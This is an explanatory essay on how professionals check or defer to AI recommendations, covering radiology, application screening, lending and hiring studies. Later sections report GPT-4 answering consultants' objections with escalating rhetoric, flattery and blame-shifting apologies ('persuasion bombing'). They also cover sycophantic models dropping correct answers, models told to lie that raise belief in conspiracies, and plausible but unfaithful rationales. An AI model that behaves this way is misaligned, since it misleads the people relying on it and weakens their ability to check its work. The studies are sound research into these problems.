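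Each breast radiologist assessed over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. Their AI tool placed small shapes on a mammogram where it detected signs of cancer. Dr. C could not see why it had marked some flecks of calcium and not others that looked identical to her. The radiologists usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed it, which one of them called "blowing it off". They also ignored the tool when it did not mark something that worried them, since they would not cancel a biopsy because of the tool's output.

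Ignoring most of the marks may have been reasonable, because even a fairly accurate tool produces mainly false alarms when a disease is rare. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the tool marks 4 of them along with 100 of the 995 healthy women. Only 4 of its 104 marks are correct. A radiologist who reads 100 mammograms a day would see about ten false alarms a day and one correct mark every two or three days, often on a cancer that was already obvious.

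Radiologists still complain of this with newer tools. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI that detects bleeding in the brain. Only 18.5% found false alarms acceptably infrequent. About half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but just 3.1% did when it conflicted with their first impression. The rest may still have looked again, like Dr. T, who did not simply trust the marks either. Nearly a third (32.3%) felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, so some may have spent time on alerts they expected to be false.

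The pediatric radiologists had a simpler task. To assess whether a child was growing normally, they compared an X-ray of the hand with a textbook that had one standard image for each year of age. The AI gave its estimates in years and months, such as 11 years 8 months, and the radiologists could not understand how it reached such precise figures.

Dr. D judged one boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9 years, while the tool's estimate was close to 10. She tried to find out why, but she could only look again at the same X-ray and book. She learned nothing new and kept her estimate. In published tests, the tool had agreed with radiologists on whether a child's bone age was normal in over 95% of cases. They could still have disagreed often about the age itself, because two estimates a year apart can both fall within the normal range. Some of the differences that troubled the radiologists may therefore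 not have affected the diagnosis.

Dr. D and a colleague wondered whether the tool was using the wrist bones, which Dr. D weighted less than the bones nearer the fingertips. A map of the areas that most influenced the result might have helped them find out. Such maps were available for the underlying algorithm, but the hospital had not installed them.

### What the radiologists needed in order to question the tool

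People can notice that they disagree with a machine only if they have a judgement of their own. Designers sometimes make users record one before they see the machine's output, which is called *cognitive forcing*. The hospital's procedures also led radiologists in all three departments to form an opinion before they saw the AI's. Two of the departments still rarely investigated disagreements, so a prior judgement was not enough.

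The radiologists also needed evidence that could settle a disagreement with the AI. The chest department had hundreds of slices, adjustable contrast and often earlier scans, while the pediatric department had one X-ray. The breast radiologists could consult earlier mammograms, medical records and sometimes ultrasound, so they lacked time more than evidence. The chest radiologists were also busy, but they thought the tool was worth the extra time.

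That belief came partly from experience. The chest radiologists had seen their tool find real nodules, while the breast radiologists had spent years reviewing marks that seemed useless. But people who stop examining a tool's results stop finding out when it is right. The maker of the breast tool had updated it many times, and a department that had given up on it could easily have missed an improvement.

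The kind of help each tool offered may also have mattered. Radiologists reading lung scans worried mainly about overlooking a nodule, and a circle showed them where to look. Once they looked, they could often decide for themselves. Breast radiologists found it harder to judge whether a visible abnormality was malignant. When the tool marked something they had already seen and judged, it gave them a second opinion but no new evidence.

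Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three similar factors: whether the tool reduces uncertainty, how much time people have, and how rich their other evidence is. Seniority and general attitudes to AI probably do not explain the difference, because senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways and all three departments welcomed new technology. But the departments differed in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which factor mattered most.

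The study draws on Karen Barad's philosophy and treats opacity as something that arises when people use a tool, rather than as a fixed property of the tool. The comparison supports a modest version of this idea, since three equally unexplained tools caused lasting difficulty in only two departments. The chest radiologists knew no more than their colleagues about how their tool worked, but they could manage without knowing because they needed to decide whether a spot was a nodule, and they could often tell from the scan.

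Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when experts do not relate the AI's claims to their own, the arrangement is close to automation. This is true of people who accept every result without thinking, but the breast and pediatric radiologists mostly kept their first opinions, so they worked almost as if they had no AI.

### Whether questioning improved the diagnoses

The hospital lacked full information about what later happened to patients, so nobody could tell how many of the overrides were correct. The two nodules Dr. T added may have been harmless, and the mark he rejected may have been a real nodule. In the breast department, one radiologist asked a patient to return because of an area the AI had not marked, and a colleague judged it benign after seeing new images. Following the AI might have spared the patient the second visit, but only long-term follow-up could confirm that the AI was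 right.

The findings also come from one well-funded hospital, where leading specialists used tools from 2019. Lebovitz and colleagues expect less questioning in hospitals that have fewer resources and buy AI hoping to save time.

Studies that check radiologists and AI against a known answer give mixed results. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, recorded 319 readings in which consultants disagreed with an AI. The AI was right in 174 of them (55%), including 157 cancers that the consultant had missed, so always keeping their own opinion made the consultants slightly less accurate than the AI alone. Ordinary screening might give a different result, because cancer is much rarer there than in these readings and more of the disagreements would be false alarms.

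Radiologists did far better in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which tested an AI on children with a brittle-bone disease. A majority of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 cases, and the majority was right in 76. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because a majority of several radiologists is usually more reliable than one. Even so, the two studies show that habitually ignoring the AI can be harmful with one tool and sensible with another.

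How often radiologists reject an AI's findings can also change with time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined 117,063 scans of patients with suspected blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists. Slightly more than half of the scans were taken after the hospital system introduced an AI. When the AI detected a clot, it displayed the relevant image with a heat map over the suspicious area. Radiologists rejected 30% of these flags in the first year and about 12% by the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right or stopped checking it carefully. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no independent diagnosis for each scan.

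Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert before signing the report. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of alerts accepted 81% of the AI's positive findings, and so did those who did it for about 45%. The group in between, at about 26%, accepted 91%. They suggest that the radiologists who did this least were bypassing the tool, while those who did it most were checking it, much as the breast and chest radiologists had done. Cursor movements are a crude measure of thought, but the result shows that people who engage with a tool very differently can override it equally often.

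Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others rejected almost none. Chance may account for part of this difference, because the median radiologist read about five scans a month and the AI flagged roughly one in ten, which would give only about seven flags a year.

### Experts who cannot overrule the AI

The radiologists could always reject a result. In other organisations, experts have lost that power but must still present the AI's decisions to the people who receive them. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares three such groups: loan consultants at a German bank, seed sorters at a biotechnology company, and recruiters at a consumer goods firm. The researchers use the word "clients" for the people these experts answered to, although the seed sorters' and recruiters' clients were managers in the same company.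 The table shows how each group explained the decisions.

| | Loan consultants | Seed sorters | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | Bank customers | Supply chain managers | Senior managers |
| Did clients see the expertise as unique? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did the experts meet the same clients often? | No | Yes | Yes |
| First way of explaining | Masking | Masking | Showcasing |
| Later way of explaining | Masking | Enhancing | Calibrating |
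| Result | Customers remained unconvinced | Managers relied on the sorters more | Managers used the AI's scores more |

*Masking* means hiding the AI's output and giving an explanation from one's own expertise. The bank's AI produced a page of reasons for each rejection, but consultants kept the screen turned away from customers. If the AI's reason made no sense to the consultants, they made up another, such as a new income threshold. One consultant blamed a customer's credit history, and when the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be an entry the customer didn't know about. Customers rarely argued, because they assumed the consultant knew best, and some planned to try another bank. If the consultant had turned the screen around, a customer who saw "unstable financial situation" could at least have brought evidence of a steady income.

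The seed sorters began in the same way. Their machine assessed seeds and immediately separated good from bad. When managers asked why it had rejected a batch, the sorters mentioned colour or size without knowing whether either had mattered. The managers complained that they needed more detail to decide which country should receive the seed. The sorters then studied the machine's images and noticed features that might mean some seeds would sprout late. They ran small research projects to compare such features with results in the field, and discussed the images with managers every week. Mayer and colleagues call it *enhancing* when experts add new knowledge of their own to the AI's output.

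Like the chest radiologists, the sorters had evidence beyond the machine's verdict. Buyers also told them how the seed had turned out, feedback the radiologists lacked. These reports could show whether an image feature predicted poor growth, but not that the AI had used that feature. The sorters' explanations could therefore be useful without accurately describing how the AI had reached its verdict.

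Recruiters had less authority to protect, since senior managers thought they could predict which candidates would succeed better than the recruiters could. The recruiters welcomed the AI's personality scores as objective support and put them on their slides, a practice called *showcasing*. Managers were impressed at first but then asked what the numbers meant, and one asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiters spent four months working with the developers on a new report that compared candidates with high- and low-performing employees and suggested interview questions. Adjusting the AI's output in this way, so that it seems self-explanatory, is called *calibrating*.

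How well the experts did depended on two conditions. Experts emphasised either their own knowledge or the AI's output, depending on whether clients saw their expertise as unique. They learned what was wrong with their explanations and improved them only if they had frequent, detailed contact with clients. The bank's customers came once or a few times over several years and seldom complained, so the consultants had little reason to change.

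Success here meant that clients understood and accepted the decisions, not that the decisions were right. The recruiters had chosen the comparison groups in the new report, but to managers the result seemed neutral and machine-made. One manager argued for hiring a candidate partly because her AI score was the highest. Calibrating made the scores easier to use but also hid human choices that a manager might have wanted to question.

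### Projections that look certain

Experts can also weaken their own position by making an AI's output too convincing. Leonardi and Leavell (2026), in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, call this problem *artificial certainty*, the illusion that an uncertain future is known. They compared two regional planning organisations in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, a program that simulates how policies might affect land use and traffic over 20 years, down to individual plots of land.

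Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes the study, which drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation. Ocean's planners showed the public detailed 3D graphics and spoke of what would happen. People began to treat the projections as reality and saw little need for the planners' guidance. Mountain's planners limited the detail, used ordinary charts and presented the model as one aid to their judgement. They kept their authority, and their audiences still saw the future as uncertain.

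The pediatric radiologists, by contrast, distrusted bone ages that were precise to the month because they knew how little a single X-ray could show. The public has no such experience with 20-year projections, so people depend more on experts to tell them how uncertain the figures are. But Mountain's planners also limited the public's role in the modelling. This helped the planners remain the interpreters of the projections, and it may have made it harder for residents to challenge the underlying assumptions.

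## Screeners and loan officers who were offered the AI's reasons

The radiologists' tools gave no reasons, so a study of their work could not show whether reasons would have helped them catch mistakes. An experiment can test this by giving everyone the same recommendation but only some people an explanation. Early results were discouraging, with researchers from the University of Washington and Microsoft reporting in 2021 that explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*.

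Language models have since made it easy to attach a fluent explanation to any recommendation. The explanation may not reflect how the recommendation was reached, because the model writes it like any other text, by predicting likely words.

### Health proposals with and without a rationale

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures, received over 2,200 applications for its 2024 challenges, more than its staff could comfortably screen. In the working paper *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested whether the language model GPT-4 could help. They recruited 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 community screeners (students or recent graduates) to judge 48 of the 531 proposals submitted to a health equity challenge.

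A proposal had to meet five criteria to pass. Staff considered three of them objective: whether the proposal had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge question and used technology. For the other two, which were subjective, screeners had to judge whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

For each criterion, GPT-4 wrote reasoning and a short explanation, then gave a percentage for how likely the proposal was to meet it. The researchers treated anything below 75% as a failure. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, but chose it because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. The AI recommended 20 of the 48 proposals.

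Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation on each criterion, or the same recommendations with a rationale of around 200 words for each. Everyone could read the full application, and a timer counted down two and a half minutes per proposal. The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched the AI's. The first column covers decisions made without seeing the AI's recommendations, so it shows how often screeners would have agreed anyway.

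| | No AI | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when the AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when the AI rejected on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreement when the AI rejected on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| Share of proposals that screeners passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

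The AI's recommendation alone raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and adding a rationale raised it by only two more. The rationale mattered mainly for subjective rejections, where screeners overrode 56% of the recommendations without a rationale but only 44% of those with one. It made no significant difference for rejections on objective criteria. Experts responded to both kinds of rejection much as the community screeners did. But the AI rejected only 28 proposals in all, so the result for subjective rejections is based on few cases.

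Screeners who worked without AI rarely agreed with the subjective rejections. In interviews, staff said they often gave a proposal the benefit of the doubt if they saw no clear objective reason to reject it. They may therefore have overridden the AI in these cases because their standard was more generous, not because they thought it had misread the application.

Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks in three of the four sessions, as a rough measure of engagement. When the AI gave a rationale for an objective rejection, more clicking was associated with more overriding. When it gave a subjective rejection without a rationale, more clicking was associated with accepting the rejection. The researchers didn't assign screeners to click more or less, and a screener who already disagreed with the AI might have clicked around to find support.

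### How the account of the experiment changed

The team has reported this experiment in several versions. The working paper focused on compliance and left decision quality to a supplementary analysis. It also suggested that language models could filter out proposals on objective criteria before people saw them. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later conference paper covering 3,002 decisions, emphasised that explanations meant to strengthen human judgement had increased reliance on the AI. It also warned that rationales might lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

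The versions differ in what they report about decision quality. The latest version gives more prominence to wrong rejections and lost overrides. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its main conclusion that recommendations alone improved decisions and narrative explanations did not.

| Version | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper | Better than no AI | Worse than a bare recommendation |
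| Conference paper, 2025 | Better than no AI | Better than no AI, but no better than a bare recommendation |
| 2026 version | Better than no AI | No improvement on no AI |

All three support giving recommendations without a rationale, and none found that adding one improved decisions further. They disagree about whether a recommendation with a rationale was still better than no AI, possibly in part because they measured decisions differently. The working paper used quality ratings from external judges, while the 2026 version compared decisions with the verdicts of four experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary on a technology company's blog. Neither measure shows whether a rejected venture would have succeeded.

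The 2026 version also finds that rationales reduced "productive overrides", its term for correct overrides. Screeners who saw a rationale were especially likely to follow the AI's rejections. They turned away substantially more proposals that the experts would have advanced, though they also let through fewer weak ones. Wright describes all 228 participants as experienced evaluators, although more than two-thirds of them were the students and recent graduates.

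Wright and Okoone report the direction of the effect on correct overrides but not the number in each condition, though the working paper's figures allow a rough estimate. For every 100 subjective rejections, there were about 12 fewer overrides when the rationale was shown. If those 12 lost overrides account for the whole difference between the two AI conditions, and decisions became no more accurate, at least six of them would have been correct, because losing mostly mistaken overrides would have improved accuracy.

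Overrides at this stage may be worthwhile even if most of them are wrong, because more reviewers will assess a weak proposal that passes, while a rejected one is normally out of the competition. If losing a good proposal is three times as bad as advancing a weak one, overriding rejections does more good than harm when more than 25% of those overrides are correct.

MIT Solve went on to use an AI tool in its real screening process. The tool estimated each application's chance of passing and sorted applications into passes, failures and a middle group for staff to decide. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports an audit of 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed. Staff agreed with 70 of the tool's decisions. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff would have failed, which MIT Solve considers the safer kind of error.

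The tool's reasons were less reliable than its verdicts. When staff and the tool both rejected an application, staff found at least one of its selected failure reasons incorrect 53% of the time. They judged 63% of its longer written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. This makes it harder to catch wrong verdicts by looking for bad reasons, because a screener who overrides the tool whenever a reason is wrong will also overturn many correct verdicts.

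### Loan evaluators who noticed contradictions

Reasons helped more in a field experiment on lending, which Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. Evaluators received recommendations from a highly accurate algorithm, and the experiment varied whether they could also see the main factors behind each recommendation. Seeing the factors did not substantially increase how often they overrode the algorithm, but it made their overrides more selective and more effective, with a larger share correcting errors.

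Evaluators were more likely to override when they noticed that the highlighted factors seemed inconsistent, which Lu calls "self-contradiction". For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant while highlighting a steady income and a clean repayment record, giving the evaluator a specific reason to look again.

The evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone. The gains came from a fairly small set of cases, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Qualified applicants benefited most, because wrongful rejections fell without a significant rise in approved loans that later defaulted. Lu does not give the size of these effects. The algorithm was so accurate that there were few errors to correct, so overall accuracy may have improved only slightly, even if the improvement mattered greatly to the applicants concerned.

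Showing reasons reduced wrongful rejections in lending but increased them at MIT Solve. The form of the reasons may explain the difference. The loan evaluators saw separate factors, which could conflict with each other or with the rest of the application. The MIT Solve screeners read continuous prose that GPT-4 had written to accompany its verdict, and fluent prose can easily hide such conflicts.

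Both groups seem to have treated coherence as a sign that the AI was right. Lane and colleagues' conference paper found that persuasive rationales and consistency across the five criteria drove agreement with the AI. Coherence is a useful sign only if explanations tend to read worse when the model is wrong. The two experiments involved different tasks and people, so comparing them can't show that the form of the reasons caused the difference.

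### Biased recommendations without reasons

Research on hiring shows a risk in giving staff only the recommendation, as an organisation might decide to do on the basis of the MIT Solve results. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Names and memberships of student or cultural organisations signalled each candidate's race. The researchers had tested the work histories beforehand to make sure they did not differ meaningfully in quality.

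A simulated AI recommended candidates without giving reasons. Each participant completed one task with no recommendations, one with neutral recommendations and two with biased ones. The neutral AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate. The moderately biased AI favoured a group at rates based on how real language models screen résumés, and the severely biased AI recommended only candidates from one group.

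Participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI favoured a group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time, whether its bias matched or contradicted common American stereotypes about race and job status, so their own prejudices can't explain the result. Under some conditions, even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant followed the bias. Participants were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotypes if they took a test of unconscious associations before the task.

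The candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could not have found the bias by checking whether a recommended candidate was good enough. The bias was in the pattern of recommendations, which is hard to see for someone who decides one case at a time. An explanation stating that race had affected a candidate's score would have exposed the bias in a single case. Wilson and colleagues did not include explanations, so their experiment can't show whether people would have acted on one.

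### Loan explanations that people avoided

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested how people respond when an explanation reveals bias. Participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, using an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit.

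Whether those overrides were correct depends on what the loan officer is supposed to achieve. If the only aim was profit, they were mistakes. But a participant could accept that the prediction was accurate and still object to penalising someone for her sex. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, that participant is challenging the decision-maker's norms rather than its beliefs, so counting defaults cannot settle the dispute.

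When their own bonuses depended on repayment, participants still sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. Chan considers this consistent with *wilful ignorance*, in which people avoid information that would make a profitable choice uncomfortable. Loan officers who learn that the AI penalises women have to risk part of their bonus or knowingly profit from the penalty. They can follow the predictions with a clearer conscience if they never see the explanations.

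Chan's other comparisons support this interpretation. The avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial or when borrowers' demographic details were hidden. If participants had simply disliked reading explanations, they should have avoided the financial ones too.

People may also pass up explanations because they undervalue them. In a secondary experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and improved their decisions. Chan attributes this to a failure of *contingent reasoning*, or working out in advance what one would do after each possible answer.

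Suppose an AI rates some loan applicants as high-risk, and a loan officer knows that all of them have just paid off a large debt that still appears in their records. For half of them, the rating rests mainly on the debt, and 90% of these applicants would repay a new loan. For the other half, it rests on low income, and only 20% would repay. The officer can't tell the two groups apart without an explanation.

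On average, 55% of the applicants would repay. To make the most correct decisions, an officer without explanations should approve them all, and will be right 55% of the time. An officer with explanations can approve the applicants whose rating is based on the debt and reject the others, and will be right for 90% of the first group and 80% of the second, or 85% overall.

The explanation improves accuracy by 30 percentage points because it shows whether the officer's private information undermines the AI's prediction, although by itself it reveals nothing new about the applicant. To see that the explanation would help before asking for it, the officer has to imagine both possible answers and notice that they would lead to different decisions.

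The benefit also depends on the explanation being faithful. If it named the debt or the income at random, an officer who relied on it would approve half the applicants at random and be right only 50% of the time, which is worse than having no explanation. A plausible but unfaithful rationale from a language model could therefore do harm where a faithful one would be most useful.

### Persuasion, less checking or avoidance

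A rationale could have reduced correct overrides at MIT Solve in two obvious ways. Screeners may have examined the proposal and then found the AI's argument more convincing than their own, or they may have read the argument instead of examining the proposal. The 2026 version combines these possibilities when it describes rationales as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The two problems call for different remedies. People misled by an argument may need to hear the opposing case, while people who have stopped checking may need more time or a stronger incentive to check.

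The experiment cannot cleanly separate the two. Decision times did not differ between conditions, and the differences in mouse clicks were only marginally significant. But screeners could have spent the same total time in different ways. A screener who read all five rationales would have had to read about 1,000 words in two and a half minutes, with almost no time left for the application. Researchers could learn more by giving some screeners extra time, or by varying the rationale's fluency while keeping its content the same.

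GPT-4 also wrote rationales for the objective criteria, but these did not increase agreement, which suggests that fluency alone is not enough to persuade people. Perhaps screeners could check for themselves whether a proposal had a prototype, but had no comparable way to check whether it deserved a reviewer's time. Screeners also overrode only 18% of the objective rejections that came without a rationale, so there was less room for rationales to increase agreement.

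Ruth Cohen and colleagues compared written explanations with a simpler aid, the model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. People caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw an explanation and 37.5% when they saw the estimate, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The first version of Cohen's paper called this a "persuasion paradox". A revision in August 2026 dropped the word "persuasion" and reported that the differences among the four kinds of support tested were not statistically significant (p = .055). The figures are therefore weak evidence that explanations prevent people from catching errors.

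Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that people would accept fewer wrong answers if engaging with an explanation took less effort or brought more benefit. This could help explain why the loan evaluators did better than the MIT Solve screeners, because a short list of factors is easier to compare with an application than several paragraphs of argument.

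Wilful ignorance is easier to identify because people can show it before they read anything. Chan could observe it by letting participants choose whether to see an explanation, and could test the motive by changing what the explanation would reveal. The MIT Solve experiment gave rationales to everyone in one condition, so it could not detect avoidance. Its results may also apply poorly to workplaces where staff have to open an explanation themselves.

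Lane and colleagues suggest showing reasons both for and against a proposal, Okoone reports, which might make a one-sided argument less convincing. Several MIT Solve screeners asked to form their own opinions before seeing the AI's, a form of cognitive forcing that would require them to examine the proposal first. Neither change would remove a loan officer's financial motive for avoiding an explanation. Even if a lender showed explanations by default, an officer whose pay depends on repayment would still have a reason to ignore them.

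## Consultants who challenged a chatbot's answer

The screeners at MIT Solve could read GPT-4's rationale but could not reply to it. Someone using a chatbot can object, ask for evidence or suggest another answer, and the chatbot will reply. Supporters of joint explanation want this exchange, but it also changes what the person is contesting. The radiologists' tools marked a scan with circles that stayed the same, whereas a chatbot responds to each objection with new text to assess.

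In 2023, consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to advise a fictitious company on which of its clothing brands to invest in. Steven Randazzo and colleagues found that when consultants questioned the model's advice, it kept defending its answer, and did so more intensely the more they objected. The researchers call this *persuasion bombing*. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes the study for the MIT Sloan School of Management, where one of the researchers teaches. Another of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, also worked on the study of radiologists.

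### A case designed to mislead GPT-4

The task matches one in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a randomised experiment with 758 BCG consultants. Participants received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interviews contained details that changed what the figures meant. The researchers and BCG wanted a case that consultants would solve but GPT-4 would get wrong if given only the instructions and files. Participants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training in how to prompt it.

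| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the written advice (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Graders who did not know which brand was right rated the recommendations for coherence. They gave wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 about 7 out of 10 and correct ones written without it about 6, so a manager who judged the work by how well it read would have preferred the wrong ones.

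Accounts of Randazzo's study disagree about its size. Walsh reports 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244. In the experiment, 244 consultants worked on the brand case with GPT-4, 125 of them with training and 119 without. Walsh describes the 72 as people who tried to validate GPT-4's output, so they are probably the ones among the 244 who challenged it.

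The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, probably from all 244 consultants, or about 18 from each. If the 72 who challenged GPT-4 had written them all, each would have sent a prompt every 28 seconds for the whole task. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* reports 132 validation attempts. If each attempt was a single prompt, only about 3% of prompts challenged GPT-4. The remaining 172 consultants (70%) never challenged it in the chat, though some may have checked the files instead. Many of the people who went wrong with GPT-4 may therefore never have challenged it, rather than challenging it and being persuaded.

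### What the consultants tried and what GPT-4 wrote back

Consultants checked the chatbot's advice in three ways, according to State of AI, a business adviser's website. Some fact-checked it, which could mean asking where a figure came from. Some pointed out inconsistencies, such as a recommendation that did not fit the data. Others disagreed and proposed an alternative.

GPT-4's replies escalated in three stages. After a consultant's first challenge, the replies added statistics and other information in support of the original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, they included apologies, flattery and promises of more effort and openness, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further questions, they used a wider mix of persuasive appeals.

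Randazzo and colleagues sorted these tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of rhetorical appeal. Appeals to credibility (*ethos*) included conspicuous calculations and apologies that made an error seem minor. One reply contained an apology for the confusion, followed by a sentence that shifted the blame to the consultant: "it seems you did not provide any financial data". Appeals to logic (*logos*) included comparisons and precise-looking figures. Appeals to emotion (*pathos*) included praise, agreement and the use of "we", as though the consultant and GPT-4 were partners.

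The apologies may be the most misleading tactic because they look like concessions. A consultant reads that she has found an error and sees a corrected calculation, but it leads to the same brand recommendation.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that large amounts of unrequested analysis could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgement. A consultant who writes a one-sentence objection may get a reply with six new figures to check. Someone with other work to do might reasonably give up while still unconvinced.

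### What the study could not show

Randazzo and colleagues had no comparison group in which GPT-4 replied neutrally to the same objections, so they could not measure how far its rhetoric changed anyone's mind. The randomised experiment shows that access to GPT-4 led to more wrong answers, but it can't show that rhetoric was the reason. Consultants may have copied the first answer they got, which would also explain why they finished sooner. Walsh does not report how many of the 72 chose the wrong brand. That number would be hard to interpret anyway, because people who objected may have read the interviews more carefully than those who did not.

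The case was designed to produce a wrong answer, which also made persistence look bad. If GPT-4 had been right, a good reply to an objection would also have added evidence and kept the conclusion. Skills4Good AI reports that all 132 attempts led to escalation, but the list of tactics includes apologies, calculations, comparisons and agreement, and it is hard to think of a helpful reply that contains none of them.

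Experiments on persuasion give better evidence that flooding people with information works. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they supplied more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length.

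False information can also persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had language models discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models with permission to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than those that argued against it. The researchers had told these models to persuade, whereas nobody gave GPT-4 that instruction in the BCG study. Still, people evidently cannot judge whether an argument is sound by how helpful it seems.

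Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, criticises the BCG study for using a model from 2023, the April version of GPT-4. This is his more serious objection, because models several generations newer may respond quite differently when challenged. He also doubts that the case has a correct answer, a weak objection, since 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI chose the brand that the researchers counted as correct. Lifshitz attributes the behaviour to a design that aims at "adoption and stickiness", but the conversation logs record only what GPT-4 wrote, not which part of its training caused it.

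### Models that abandon right answers

Many models have the opposite fault. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and three Llama models:

1. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and gave its reasoning.
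2. The researchers selected questions on which another model had answered differently. They aimed for a set in which the first model was right half the time. Whenever it was wrong, the other model was right.
3. They presented the other model's answer to the first model as an objection from the user, in several different wordings.
4. They counted how often the first model switched to the other answer.

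They also showed each model the question and both answers together, without any earlier conversation, and asked it to pick the better one. The table gives averages for the eight models, using C as an example of the other model's answer.

| How the model met the other answer | Switched overall | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal request to assess the answer, no reasoning | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
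| Formal request to assess the answer, full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Both answers side by side | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |

The models changed their answers far more often after a casual assertion with no reasons than after a complete argument. The objection in the first row also gave an answer without reasons, but it asked the model to weigh that answer against its own earlier analysis, and the models switched less than a third as often. Under every wording, the models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, but the casual assertion still made them give up three-quarters of their right answers.

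The models seldom included an apology when they switched to the user's answer. Instead, they changed or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit it. A user who wins such an argument gets a new justification that may look as good as the old one.

The same model can change right answers too readily and wrong ones not readily enough. When the user objected with full reasoning, GPT-4.1 gave up 23.5% of its right answers. It also kept 51% of its wrong ones, even though the user had supplied the right answer and an argument for it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) describes a similar tension in the role of a judge, who must be open to good arguments without simply siding with the more skilful advocate.

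Tests from 2026 show that chatbots are still sycophantic. Illingworth (2026) reports in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that UNESCO and University College London disputed correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The UNESCO report does not break down these results by model, so Illingworth tried three false climate claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations. Only ChatGPT gave way. It stopped telling him he was wrong after he said he was a scientist.

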